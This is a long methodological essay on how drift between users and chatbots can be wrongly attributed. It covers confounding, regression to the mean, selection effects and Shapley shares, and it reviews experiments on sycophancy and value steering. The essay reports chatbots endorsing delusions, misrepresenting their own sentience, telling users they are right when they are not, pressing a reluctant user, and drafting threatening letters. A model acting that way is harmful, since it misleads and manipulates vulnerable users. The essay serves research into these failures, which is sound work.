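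The return to zero at the start of each conversation creates a similar imbalance. The assumption is fair for a chatbot with no memory of earlier conversations, but a person who opens a new chat still believes what he believed in the last one. Half the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, about seven from each side, so a lasting influence on a person had little room to show up. If a person holds a belief for weeks, the model can represent it only as part of that person's starting level.

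Asking people what they believed at the time would help. In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had gone through such an episode. Interviews can distinguish role-play from belief, which labels can't, but people have to reconstruct the order of events from memory, often after changing their minds about what happened.

Mehta and colleagues suggest that chatbots may make delusions clinically more serious by increasing people's preoccupation and conviction, which is more than their labels can show. A person who writes about a delusion in message after message could well be preoccupied with it. But the labels are only yes or no, so they don't distinguish someone who is half persuaded from someone who is certain.

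The model also treats a chatbot's objection the same as a remark about the weather, since neither endorses a delusion. It therefore can't show whether a chatbot that disagreed would have helped. That question is an important part of the original dispute, because under the alternative account, disagreement would have made no difference. Mehta and colleagues leave refusals and corrections for later work.

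### People who reported harm

All nineteen participants had a bad experience and gave their logs to a study of chatbot harm. People whose delusions developed without a chatbot's help have little reason to join a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and neither do people who received the same flattering replies but found them silly and stopped chatting. The sample therefore favours cases in which the user and the chatbot seem to have changed together, which is what the analysis was meant to test.

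Mehta and colleagues reply that their findings apply only to this dataset, and that even a tiny fraction of chatbot users can amount to hundreds of thousands of people. Those numbers are a good reason to study such cases, but they don't remove the bias from the estimates. The people in that fraction who never reported harm may have influenced their chatbots, and been influenced by them, quite differently from those who did.

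Nineteen people is also a small sample for estimating differences between individuals, however many messages they wrote. Some exchanged tens of thousands of messages and others far fewer, so heavy users have more weight in the averages. Where the model was known, it was nearly always GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5 still produced sycophantic and delusional messages in these logs, but they had too little data to compare it with GPT-4o.

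### The experiment nobody should run

The most direct test would randomly assign vulnerable people to a chatbot that endorses their delusions or to one that doesn't, and follow them for months. Mehta and colleagues rule this out as unethical because it would deliberately provoke the kind of episode that harmed their participants. They argue that, without an experiment, dependence over time is the best evidence available. The chatbot could not have influenced the user without such dependence, so finding none would have counted against the feedback loop.

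The ethical objection applies to experiments on the user. Researchers can test the chatbot's side of the loop without putting anyone at risk. They could take a real log, replace the chatbot's earlier endorsements with neutral replies, and compare the model's next message with the one it writes after the original log. The user's messages and the subject would stay the same, so a difference would show how much the earlier endorsements matter. Mehta and colleagues similarly recommend that developers test whether a chatbot can recover after endorsing a delusion, and they suggest replaying real conversations to make such tests realistic. If the flywheel account is right, removing the endorsements should make a large difference. If the subject of the conversation was the main cause, the chatbot would soon endorse the delusion again.

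## Why drift is hard to attribute to one participant

A conversation's subject can make two participants appear to influence each other when they don't. Labelling errors made this problem worse in the delusional conversations, but it can occur even when every score is correct. Attribution can also fail for other reasons.

### A shared topic that looks like influence

In an invented example, each conversation has a topic that sets a tone, S, which stays the same throughout. Some topics are grim and others are cheerful. Every message scores S plus some random variation of its own:

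U_t = S + e_t

M_t = S + f_t

S, e_t and f_t are all independent of each other, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The user doesn't react to the chatbot's tone, and the chatbot doesn't react to the user's. A researcher who doesn't know this fits the usual regression:

U_t = b·U_{t−1} + c·M_{t−1} + error

The best-fitting b and c leave an error that is uncorrelated with both predictors. Each score has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, and any two messages have a covariance of 1 because they share only S. So

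2b + c = 1

b + 2c = 1

and b = c = 1/3. The regression predicts that the user's next message will be a third of a point more hostile for every extra point of hostility in the chatbot's reply, although the true effect is zero. The chatbot's equation gives the same two coefficients. The example shows what a shared topic can do, and isn't an explanation of any study's results.

Collecting more conversations makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove its bias. Adding earlier messages to the regression doesn't remove it either, because each message is a noisy clue to S and the regression averages the clues. With n earlier messages from each participant, each coefficient shrinks to 1/(2n + 1), but the chatbot's coefficients add up to n/(2n + 1), which rises from 0.33 with one message each to 0.45 with five.

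An apparent difference in influence between the two directions can also be false. If the chatbot's messages stay closer to the topic's tone, with a random variance of 0.25 instead of 1, they give more information about S. The coefficient in both equations is then 2/3 for the chatbot's message and 1/6 for the user's, so the chatbot appears to influence the user four times as strongly as the user influences the chatbot.

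Researchers who study friendship have the same problem. In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) give the example of Ian, who jumps off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Joey may have inspired him, they may have become friends because both love thrills, or they may both be standing on a bridge that is collapsing. Shalizi and Thomas prove that if hidden traits affect both who becomes friends and how they behave, observational data can't separate influence from similarity without strong assumptions, even after controlling for the friends' earlier behaviour.

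Shalizi and Thomas also tested an argument that Christakis and Fowler had used in a 2007 study of obesity. Sometimes one person names another as a friend but isn't named in return. According to the argument, if the named friend's behaviour predicts the namer's better than the reverse, the friend must be influencing the namer, because a shared cause would affect both people alike. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network with no influence and still found such asymmetries.

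*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) distinguishes similarities that predate a friendship from experiences that friends share. Both have counterparts in conversations with chatbots. Someone who wants to flirt may choose a flirtatious companion chatbot, so the two are similar from the start. Dana's dispute with a landlord is a shared experience, because she and her chatbot are both responding to it.

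But the chatbot wrote about the landlord only because Dana mentioned him, so in one sense she caused all of it. The invented example rules out only an effect of her tone, because the drafts would have been just as stern if she had described the same dispute more calmly. A claim about influence therefore needs to specify what would have been different and what would have stayed the same.

### What a random intercept removes

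Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, proposed separating stable differences from changes over time. Applied to conversations, their model splits each score into three parts:

U_t = μ_t + I + u_t

Here μ_t is the average score at round t across all conversations, I is this conversation's stable level (the *random intercept*), and u_t is the remainder. The chatbot's scores are split in the same way, and the regression then uses only the remainders. In the invented example, I equals S and the remainders are pure noise, so both coefficients fall from 1/3 to 0.

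Hamaker and colleagues showed that ignoring stable differences can lead researchers to the wrong conclusion about whether an influence exists, which direction is stronger, and whether the effect is positive or negative. *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* reports simulations in which the cross-lagged panel model was very likely to produce false effects and sometimes underestimated real ones. Usami (2022), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*, compared the models on six rounds of data on how much smoking 4,671 adolescents saw in films and how much they smoked. The cross-lagged coefficients differed between models in size, statistical significance and sign.

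Psychologists usually give each person a separate intercept in their models. Here, as with the delusion logs, each conversation needs its own intercept, because the same person discusses different topics in different conversations.

The model also needs at least three measurements of each participant to distinguish a stable level from an effect of the previous message. Subtracting each conversation's average can create a false effect when conversations are short. If a participant's four scores vary at random around a fixed level, a score above their average must be offset by scores below it. The regression would then estimate a self-influence of −1/3 even though there is none.

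A random intercept can't remove a topic that changes. Suppose the tone still has a variance of 1 but now wanders from round to round, with a correlation of 0.5 between one round and the next and no lasting level. For the user's message, the equations become

2b + c = 0.5

b + 2c = 0.5

so b = c = 1/6. The chatbot's reply belongs to the same round as the user's message and so shares its tone exactly. With c′ for the effect of the user's message and b′ for the effect of the chatbot's own previous reply, the equations are

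2c′ + 0.5b′ = 1

0.5c′ + 2b′ = 0.5

which give c′ = 0.47 and b′ = 0.13. The user now appears to influence the chatbot nearly three times as strongly as the chatbot influences the user. The whole difference comes from the order in which they write.

A researcher could also remove any steady trend by giving each conversation its own slope. Usami warns that this can remove the changes the researcher wants to study. The risk is especially serious in a study of drift, because drift often appears as a gradual trend.

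A trait that never changes can still produce a trend. Suppose Dana's temper adds one point of hostility to every message, and half of each message's hostility carries over to the next. Starting from zero, her scores would be 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.88, rising towards 2. Subtracting a constant from her scores wouldn't remove the rise. If the chatbot's scores rise for a similar reason, the two may seem to be influencing each other. Usami calls a stable trait that acts this way an *accumulating factor*. Economists' dynamic panel models allow for accumulating factors, but the standard random-intercept model doesn't.

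A related objection to the random-intercept model is that it handles hidden constant causes correctly only under narrow conditions. *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward* (Hamaker, 2023) describes the choice of model as a continuing disagreement. Usami recommends choosing a model that matches the assumed causes, then fitting the alternatives to see whether the result holds. If the chatbot is the stronger influence in one reasonable model and the user is in another, the data are not enough to determine which has more influence.

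### Extreme messages are usually followed by milder ones

In the study by Heffner and colleagues, users' sentiment rose during conversations on negative topics and fell during conversations on positive ones. *Regression to the mean* may explain this. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) explain in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* that whenever two measurements are imperfectly correlated and one is extreme, the other will on average be less extreme.

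In the first invented example, the correlation between two of a user's messages is 0.5. Suppose a researcher selects conversations in which the user's first message is 4 points more hostile than average. On average, half of that extra hostility comes from the topic and half from chance, so the second message will average only 2 points above the mean, and the researcher could easily mistake this drop for the chatbot calming users down.

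Regression to the mean also works in reverse. In the 1880s, Francis Galton found that tall parents had shorter children on average, and that tall children had shorter parents on average. If a researcher selects conversations because they ended in extreme hostility, the earlier messages will look milder, and the conversations will appear to have escalated. This could affect any collection of conversations that people donated or posted because of how they ended.

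Better scoring wouldn't remove regression to the mean. *Ignoring regression to the mean leads to unsupported conclusion about obesity* points out that it can occur without any measurement error. People's messages vary, and even a perfect judge would record that variation.

Chance variation is a poor explanation for Heffner and colleagues' result, though, because they classified topics as positive or negative using the happiness of a separate group of journal writers, not the sentiment of the chat users' own first messages. Unusually gloomy and unusually cheerful first messages should therefore roughly cancel out within each group of topics. But the effect of the opening question doesn't cancel out, because everyone with the same topic received the same question. A person asked to describe feeling very low will write a gloomy first message. In later messages, people answer the chatbot's follow-ups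 instead, so the effect of the opening question may fade.

*Scientific Misunderstanding*, a reply to Shiffrin and colleagues, objects that saying scores changed "because of regression" explains nothing by itself. Here the explanation would be that the question's effect fades, which researchers could test.

The chatbot's scores give some support to this explanation. On positive topics, users' sentiment fell while the chatbot's hardly changed. The chatbot was usually more positive than the user, so moving towards its tone should have raised users' scores. Something else must have lowered them, and the same process may have raised users' scores on negative topics.

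A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose users' sentiment moved towards the middle by P points per round on both kinds of topic, and the chatbot also raised it by L points per round. The reported slopes would then mean

L + P = 0.94

L − P = −0.37

so L is about 0.29 and P about 0.66. Under this assumption, the chatbot would account for less than a third of the improvement on negative topics. The two pulls are unlikely to be exactly equal, since negative topics may start further from the middle, so 0.29 isn't an estimate of the chatbot's effect. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recommends measuring the pull directly, either in a control group or during a period without the intervention.

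Comparisons between chatbots can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose chatbot A's users average 6 for hostility in both their first and last messages, and chatbot B's users average 3 in both. All four sets of scores have the same spread, and the correlation between first and last scores is 0.5 within each group. Neither group changes on average, but among users who started at 4.5, A's will average 5.25 at the end and B's 3.75. A researcher who adjusts for the first message will therefore conclude that chatbot A makes people 1.5 points more hostile than chatbot B does.

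This is *Lord's paradox*, which the statistician Frederic Lord described in 1967 using the weights of boys and girls over a school year. Shiffrin and colleagues think the unadjusted comparison is right, but they cite many statisticians who have defended the adjusted one. In the chatbot example, neither analysis can explain why more hostile people used chatbot A in the first place. Assigning people to chatbots at random would make the groups similar at the start, and the two analyses would then agree on average.

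### Long conversations are the ones people chose to continue

A graph of average hostility by round can rise even if no participant changes. Suppose 160 calm users always score 2 and 160 angry users always score 6. After each round, half of the remaining calm users leave, while the angry users all stay:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm users remaining | 160 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
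| Angry users remaining | 160 | 160 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Average hostility | 4.0 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 5.8 |

Plotting each user separately would give 320 flat lines. Including only the conversations that reached round 5 would also remove the false rise but could create a different problem.

Suppose half of all users are sceptical and half are credulous, chatbots come in the same two kinds, and the pairing is random. At first, half of the pairs match. If people leave when the chatbot doesn't share their attitude, every long conversation will be between a matching pair. A researcher who studies only long conversations might conclude that users and chatbots had converged, when the mismatched pairs had stopped talking.

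Yao (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, gives this kind of selection a central role. In Yao's account, some dissatisfied users leave, and those who stay keep correcting and approving the chatbot's replies until the replies suit them better. This process involves both selection and real adaptation, and Yao presents no data showing how much each contributes.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* reports that after a chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, the rest of the conversation was over 50% longer on average than after other messages. As with romantic messages, it is unclear whether these messages prolong conversations or longer conversations produce more of them. Longer conversations also have more weight in any analysis that counts every message equally, since one with 200 messages counts as much as twenty with 10 each.

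To measure this selection, researchers need the conversations that ended early as well as the long ones, and preferably a record of why people left. A transcript can be short because the person got a useful answer in one round or because they left in disgust.

### A transcript with two authors

Dana's chatbot wrote its threatening draft in response to a transcript it and Dana had written together, so it is unclear what it would mean to say the model drifted by itself.

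*Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) defines drift as a gradual shift from a baseline to "a state that the system would not typically reach on its own", and applies the term to changes in people's thinking and behaviour. This definition includes the cause, so a researcher can't call a change drift without some idea of what the person would have done without the AI. "On its own" is even harder to interpret for a chatbot, because a chatbot writes nothing until someone sends it a message.

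"The model drifted by itself" could mean that its replies would change even if every user message were neutral. It could also mean that its own earlier replies pushed it further, regardless of what the user wrote. Or it could mean that it changed more than another model would have with the same user messages.

These definitions can give different answers. Suppose a chatbot responds to one angry message with a stern draft, then makes each new draft a little sterner than the last, even though the user stays calm afterward. With only neutral messages it would never have become stern, so by the first definition it didn't drift by itself. By the second it did, because each stern draft made the next one sterner. By the third, the answer depends on which other model the researcher chooses. A paper that reports model drift should say which definition it uses, and researchers who run experiments that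 fix one participant's messages need to choose a definition in advance.

A regression involves an implicit choice about which participant to attribute an effect to. In the model Mehta and colleagues fitted, for example, the lasting effects of a user's role-play request count mostly as the chatbot's influence on itself.

Drift can also start by chance. Random sampling might produce a mild second draft in one conversation and a stern one in another, and later replies build on whichever draft is in the transcript. A researcher who reads only the stern conversation might conclude that the model tends to be stern, even though the sternness came from random sampling.

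Yao describes a longer exchange between a chatbot and an employee who has made a serious mistake at work. She has already told the chatbot about her manager and her fear of having no other job prospects. Late at night, she asks for help with a report explaining the mistake, then repeatedly writes that she is tired and doesn't want to do it. The chatbot sympathises but keeps returning to the report and the risk to her job, until she gives in. Yao treats both as taking part in this process, because the chatbot's earlier interpretations stay in the transcript and shape its later ones.

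That description seems right, although no data support Yao's further claim that drift can slow but never reverse while a conversation continues. The scene also shows why it can be hard to tell how much each participant contributed to the change. The employee's disclosures would have done little harm if the chatbot had accepted her refusal, and even a persistent chatbot would have had less information to use if she hadn't told it about her fears.

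### When no single division is correct

Even complete information might not give a single answer. Suppose researchers know the average drift in four situations, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Ordinary model | Agreeable model |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary user** | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| **Susceptible user** | 0.30 | 0.70 |

These numbers are invented, and the example assumes no sampling error, shared topic or selection. The susceptible user and the agreeable model together produce 0.70, which is 0.60 more than the ordinary pair. The question is how to divide that 0.60.

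One way to attribute drift is to start with the ordinary pair and change one participant at a time. Replacing the ordinary user with the susceptible one raises drift from 0.10 to 0.30, so the user contributes 0.20. Then replacing the model raises it to 0.70, so the model contributes 0.40. If the model is replaced first, it contributes 0.10 (from 0.10 to 0.20) and the user contributes 0.50 (from 0.20 to 0.70). The model therefore accounts for two thirds of the increase in the first calculation but one sixth in the second, and the data give no reason to prefer either order.

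The difference between the two answers comes from the *interaction*, the amount by which the combined effect exceeds the sum of the separate ones:

0.70 − 0.30 − 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30

Half of the 0.60 therefore exists only when both risk factors are present.

The *Shapley value*, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, averages each participant's contribution over all the possible orders:

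User: (0.20 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.35

Model: (0.10 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.25

The shares add up to 0.60, and neither participant benefits from going first, because the calculation gives each participant half of the interaction effect. This is a reasonable way to divide the total, but it doesn't show which participant caused the effect.

Situations with the same Shapley shares can also call for different decisions, because the shares don't determine how much drift would fall if a developer changed the model. In the table, replacing the agreeable model with an ordinary one lowers a susceptible user's drift from 0.70 to 0.30, a fall of 0.40. Someone who saw only the Shapley shares might expect a fall of 0.25. That would be correct if drift were 0.45 with only the susceptible user and 0.35 with only the agreeable model, and the other two values stayed at 0.10 and 0.70. The two factors would then not interact,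 but the Shapley shares would still be 0.35 for the user and 0.25 for the model.

The shares also depend on how many causes the researcher counts. Suppose the model is agreeable only when it has both a certain set of weights and a certain system prompt. Counting these as two causes instead of one gives each a share of 0.15 and lowers the user's share from 0.35 to 0.30, even though the user and the conversation are the same.

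Even the size of the interaction depends on the scale. Compared with the ordinary pair, the susceptible user triples drift and the agreeable model doubles it. If these effects multiplied, the combination would produce six times 0.10, or 0.60. That is close to the actual 0.70, so most of the interaction disappears on a multiplicative scale. Readers can make whichever comparison they need if all four averages are published, but not if they are given only a single percentage for each participant.

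### Causing a change and being responsible for it

The user's Shapley share, 0.35 out of 0.60 (58%), measures contribution to drift rather than blame. A "susceptible" user might be lonely, ill or seventeen years old, and these traits can contribute to drift without the person having done anything wrong. The employee in Yao's scene contributed by confiding in a chatbot, which is an ordinary thing to do.

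Responsibility also depends on what people knew, what they could have done differently and what they owed to each other. A developer who knows that an agreeable model produces much more drift in susceptible users has a reason to change it, even if the model's Shapley share is smaller than the user's. The developer can change the model for everyone before drift occurs, while a susceptible user may not know that she is susceptible. But if a user deliberately worked around a chatbot's repeated warnings, her share of the responsibility may be larger than her causal share.

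The law separates these questions too. Under the "eggshell skull" rule in English and American law, someone who wrongfully injures an unusually fragile person generally has to pay for the whole injury, even though the fragility helped cause it. The rule applies only after a court has found that the defendant did something wrong, which a drift score can't establish.

Moral judgements can also enter earlier, when researchers choose a baseline. Calling the 0.10 case "ordinary" assumes an acceptable level of agreeableness for a chatbot. The agreeable model's measured contribution would change if researchers compared it with a model that challenges false claims, or with no chatbot. Someone who believes chatbots should challenge users has a reason to choose a different baseline from someone who believes chatbots should follow instructions.

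| Problem | False conclusion it invites | Data that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Constant shared topic | Each participant's tone influences the other's | Several rounds per conversation, with a separate intercept for each conversation |
| Changing shared topic | The participants react to each other, and the user has more influence | Topic labels for every round, or replies to other users at the same point in a similar conversation |
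| Regression to the mean | The chatbot calmed users who started out angry, or inflamed those who ended up angry | A comparison group chosen in the same way that didn't receive the chatbot's replies |
| Selection by length | Participants drift or converge as conversations go on | All conversations, including short ones, with each user's scores followed separately and reasons for leaving |
| Jointly written transcript | The model drifted by itself | Replies from the same model after the user's messages or its own earlier replies have been changed |
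| Interaction | Each participant caused a fixed percentage of the drift | Average drift for all four combinations of user and model |
| Confusing cause with responsibility | The participant with the larger causal share deserves more of the blame | Evidence of what each party knew, could have changed and had a duty to do |

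## Experiments that fix, steer or replace one participant

When a dispute makes Dana angry and her chatbot stern, a regression can mistake the dispute for influence. Experimenters can avoid this by deciding how the chatbot behaves without regard to the dispute, for example by tossing a coin. In the invented example with a shared topic, every message scored S plus some random variation, and the regression gave the chatbot's tone a coefficient of 1/3 although it had no effect. If a coin sets the chatbot's tone, that tone no longer depends on S, and the equations for the user's next message become

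2b = 1

2c = 0

so c = 0, which is correct. The user's own coefficient, b, is still too high at 1/2, because her messages still share a topic. An experiment only removes the bias for the participant whose behaviour it sets, so researchers need a second experiment with the roles reversed.

Reversing the roles is easy when the free participant is a chatbot, because a researcher can write a calm and an angry version of Dana's message and send each to fresh copies of the model. Setting a person's behaviour is harder, since someone told to act angry may write differently from someone who is angry.

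If one coin toss gives Dana a stern chatbot for the whole conversation, the experiment measures the total effect of having that chatbot, including any effect of her replies on its later drafts. To estimate c, the effect of one chatbot reply on her next message, the researcher would have to toss the coin again in every round.

### Assigning people to an agreeable or a critical chatbot

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three such experiments, with a total of 2,405 participants in the United States. They randomly assigned people to receive replies that either endorsed or disapproved of their side of a personal conflict. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

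In two of the three studies, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma adapted from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the person to be in the wrong, and then read one reply. In the third, they recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explained in an earlier preprint of the same title that they asked people to recall ambiguous conflicts because these leave room for a change of mind, and kept the stakes fairly low to avoid distress.

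| Study | Participants | Feeling in the right, agreeable minus critical | Willingness to repair, agreeable minus critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the tone of the reply | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, varying the supposed author | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

All six differences were statistically significant. In the live chat, the 95% confidence intervals ran from 0.81 to 1.26 for feeling in the right and from −0.75 to −0.22 for willingness to repair. Assuming two groups of equal size, those intervals imply a fairly large effect on feeling in the right (roughly 0.6 standard deviations) and a small effect on willingness to repair (roughly 0.25).

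The effects were smaller in the live chat even though it was longer. People know much more about their own conflicts than about a dilemma they have just read, so they may be harder to sway. The live chat also let them argue back. The imagined conflicts probably overstate a chatbot's effect on people in real conflicts.

Random assignment makes it safe to attribute these differences to the replies, but not to agreement alone, because the agreeable replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. A chatbot that agreed with the user and then described how the other person might feel could have a different effect, but Cheng and colleagues didn't test one.

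The effect attributed to a participant also always depends on the comparison. Based on the percentages in the table, people rated themselves at about 4.2 for being in the right after using the critical chatbot, and about 5.2 after using the agreeable one. The agreeable chatbot may have raised the ratings, the critical one may have lowered them, or both. A neutral chatbot would help separate these effects, but when the researchers tried neutral replies, readers often took them as approval. A group with no chatbot would have been another option.

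Cheng and colleagues also measured eleven commercial and open models, including GPT-4o and members of the Llama 3 family, and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The agreeable chatbot in the live study endorsed users about as often as leading products, so the critical chatbot was the unusual one. The experiment therefore comes close to measuring the effect of replacing an ordinary chatbot of that period with a critical one.

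The second study also varied who participants believed had written the replies. An AI system wrote all of them, but the researchers told some participants that a person had. These participants trusted the adviser more and rated the replies more highly, yet agreeable replies shifted judgements by about the same amount in both groups. The effect therefore probably does not depend on a special deference to machines. Participants who saw the adviser as objective were swayed more.

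These outcomes are mostly ratings taken straight after a single reply or conversation. As a rough check on behaviour, Cheng and colleagues analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. In the critical condition, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the agreeable condition. The researchers did not follow up to see who apologised in real life.

In the live study, people also trusted the agreeable chatbot more, rated its replies 9% higher and were 13% more willing to use it again. In a longer experiment, people assigned to the critical chatbot might therefore stop using it sooner, and the two groups would no longer be comparable despite random assignment.

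### Steering both sides at once

Cheng and colleagues set the chatbot's behaviour and measured the person. They didn't vary the person's behaviour, so their results can't show how the two behaviours combine. A *factorial* design varies both and tests the combinations.

*Model vs. User* did this with two pairs of competing values: universalism (concern for other people's welfare) against power (advancing one's own interests), and self-direction against security. In each of ten scenarios, the researchers could separately push the assistant model and the user towards either value. One language model, Gemma 4 31B, simulated all the users.

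Calling the two values in a pair *a* and *b*, the seven conditions were:

| | User not steered | User pushes a | User pushes b |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assistant not steered** | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| **Assistant steered to a** | Not tested | Tested | Tested |
| **Assistant steered to b** | Not tested | Tested | Tested |

The researchers used three assistants (Qwen3-14B and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1) and four steering methods. Two methods gave the model instructions, either once at the start or with reminders whenever an LLM judge detected drift. The other two added a vector to the model's activations, at a fixed or adjustable strength. Every conversation lasted ten rounds, and the researchers ran each combination five times.

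Without steering or pressure from the user model, the assistants mostly favoured universalism and self-direction. When only the user model pushed for a value, the assistant tended to follow. When the two sides pushed in opposite directions, the value that the assistant already favoured came out ahead on average in 39 of 48 comparisons. If the assistant's steering had always beaten the user's push, or the reverse, the favoured value would have come out ahead in exactly 24. The paper concludes that the assistant's initial bias usually determines the outcome, whichever side pushes for the favoured value.

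This result is less surprising than it sounds, because a "win" only meant that the average score was on one side of zero. If a model starts with a lean of +0.6 towards self-direction, and the user and assistant push it by 0.5 in opposite directions, the score stays at +0.6 and self-direction "wins" whichever of them pushes for it. The 39 wins could therefore come from equally strong pushes that left the model's initial lean unchanged. Comparing each score with the unsteered score instead of with zero would show who pushed harder.

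Without the two missing cells, which would steer only the assistant, nobody can calculate how much combining the steering with the user's push adds to their separate effects. The four cells in the lower right are still enough to test whether the user's push has the same effect when the assistant is steered to *a* as when it is steered to *b*.

These experiments also help to explain changes within a conversation. When the researchers instructed Qwen to favour self-direction and the user model pushed for security, Qwen's score fell from 2.10 to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second round and stayed there, for a net drift of −1.96. When the user model also pushed for self-direction, the net drift was still −1.39. Both sets of conversations began with the same instructions and opening message, so only about 0.57 of the fall is associated with the user's opposition. Most of the fall would have happened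 anyway, perhaps because the opening message raised the conflict of values so directly. Without the second condition, all of it would have looked like an effect of the user's opposition.

Steering the activations often kept the value score more stable than instructions did, but in some directions it made the text incoherent. When the fixed-strength method pushed Qwen towards security and the user pushed the same way, the model fell into repetitive loops, and an LLM judge rated the coherence of its replies 25 out of 100, compared with 83.5 without steering. A stable value score means little if the text is unreadable, so experiments that steer activations need to report coherence as well.

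A more serious limit is that all the pressure on the assistant came from a single simulated user. PRISM-X found that replacing real people with simulated users can reverse the sign of a measured influence. Real users may also give up, change the subject or be persuaded. *Model vs. User* scored only the assistant, so it doesn't show whether the user model changed its position.

### Giving one transcript to different partners

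In a factorial experiment, conversations soon diverge, and by the fifth round the assistants are answering different messages. A *transcript-continuation* design avoids this by saving one conversation and having different partners continue it from the same point.

Suppose researchers save Dana's conversation just after she calls her landlord a crook. They ask each of two models for the next draft fifty times. The spread among one model's drafts shows how much they vary by chance. The gap between the two models' averages can't come from Dana, because both models read the same words. The researchers can also swap her insult for a milder complaint and repeat the test. This gives the four averages needed to calculate an interaction, one for each combination of model and message.

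The design works less well with people. Researchers can give volunteers a copy of Dana's transcript, but the volunteers who continue her conversation aren't Dana and don't have to deal with her landlord. Cheng and colleagues' experiment with imagined conflicts resembles this design, since everyone assigned to a dilemma read the same account and only the reply differed. The effects were larger there than in the live chat.

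No study seems to have carried out the full design. The nearest is by Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, who compared two models' predictions for the same conversation history. In one of their tasks, a language model played a customer with a fixed goal, such as changing a flight, while a service agent's replies were held the same for the comparison. At each turn they calculated

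D_t = Σ q_t(y) · ln( q_t(y) / p_t(y) ),

where q_t is the tested model's probability for each possible next piece of text and p_t is the probability from a reference model, GPT-4.1, which also had the customer's original goal. This quantity is the *KL divergence*. If the tested model gives "furious" an 80% chance and "disappointed" 20%, while the reference gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.8 · ln 1.6 + 0.2 · ln 0.4 ≈ 0.19. Identical predictions give 0.

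The divergence stayed within a fairly narrow band as conversations got longer. It also did so in a second task, in which models rewrote a passage under strict rules for eight turns while receiving requests that increasingly conflicted with those rules. Dongre and colleagues conclude that drift levels off instead of growing without limit.

They also tested whether that level could be lowered. In the customer task, restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced average divergence by 6% to 12%, depending on the model. An LLM judge's ratings of how well the messages fitted the customer's goal and character rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. This is useful evidence that a simple correction works, at least for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2, which are old models. But the size of the effect is uncertain, because another table in the same paper shows divergence falling by about 30% for one of these models.

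The evidence for a force that pulls drift back to its level is much weaker. Dongre and colleagues fitted

D_{t+1} − D_t = a + b·D_t + error

to the rewriting task and took a negative b as a sign of such a force. The level at which the expected change is zero is then −a/b. But suppose there is no force and each turn's divergence is an independent random draw around a fixed average. A high value will usually be followed by a lower one, simply through regression to the mean, and b will be −1. For the 70B Llama model without reminders, b was −1.05.

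The 8B model with reminders had b = −2.44, which is also odd. Taken literally, this multiplies the distance from the supposed level by 1 − 2.44 = −1.44 at every turn, so the divergence would swing from one side of that level to the other, moving further away each time. Each fit appears to use only seven turn-to-turn changes, the most that eight turns allow, so these estimates are weak evidence. For the 70B model, the estimated level rose with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7, although the paper describes a consistent fall.

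Behaviour can also change while the divergence stays flat. If Dana's chatbot and the reference model would both write a polite note at round one and a threatening letter at round six, the divergence could be close to zero in both rounds. The comparison measures only how the two models differ, so it misses any drift they share, which may be most of it. Giving the reference model the original goal makes shared drift less likely but doesn't rule it out.

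### Replacing the person with an ideal reasoner

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) replaced the person with a formula to find out whether a chatbot could lead someone into a false belief even if she reasoned perfectly from what she was told.

The user starts undecided about a true claim, such as that vaccines are safe. In each round, she calls the claim "true" or "false" with probabilities that match her current belief. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence, each of which points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and otherwise away from it. It then reports one, and she updates her belief.

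In an impartial reply, the chatbot reports one of the two at random. In a sycophantic reply, it reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, and makes it up if necessary. A proportion π of its replies are sycophantic and the rest are impartial. The chatbot does not aim to convince her of either answer.

At first, the user assumes the chatbot is always impartial. By Bayes' rule, a report in favour of the claim multiplies her odds that it is true by (3/5)/(2/5) = 1.5, and a report against it divides them by 1.5. Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a *catastrophic delusional spiral* if she becomes at least 99% sure, wrongly, that the claim is false within 100 rounds. Reaching odds of 99 to 1 takes twelve more reports against the claim than for it, since 1.5¹¹ ≈ 86 is too low and 1.5¹² ≈ 130 is enough.

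Three in five reports from an impartial chatbot favour the truth, so reports favouring the falsehood rarely get twelve ahead. Reports from a fully sycophantic chatbot carry no information about the world. If the user happens to voice doubt early on, the chatbot confirms it, which makes her more likely to voice doubt again. Half of these users become certain of the truth, and the other half become certain of the falsehood.

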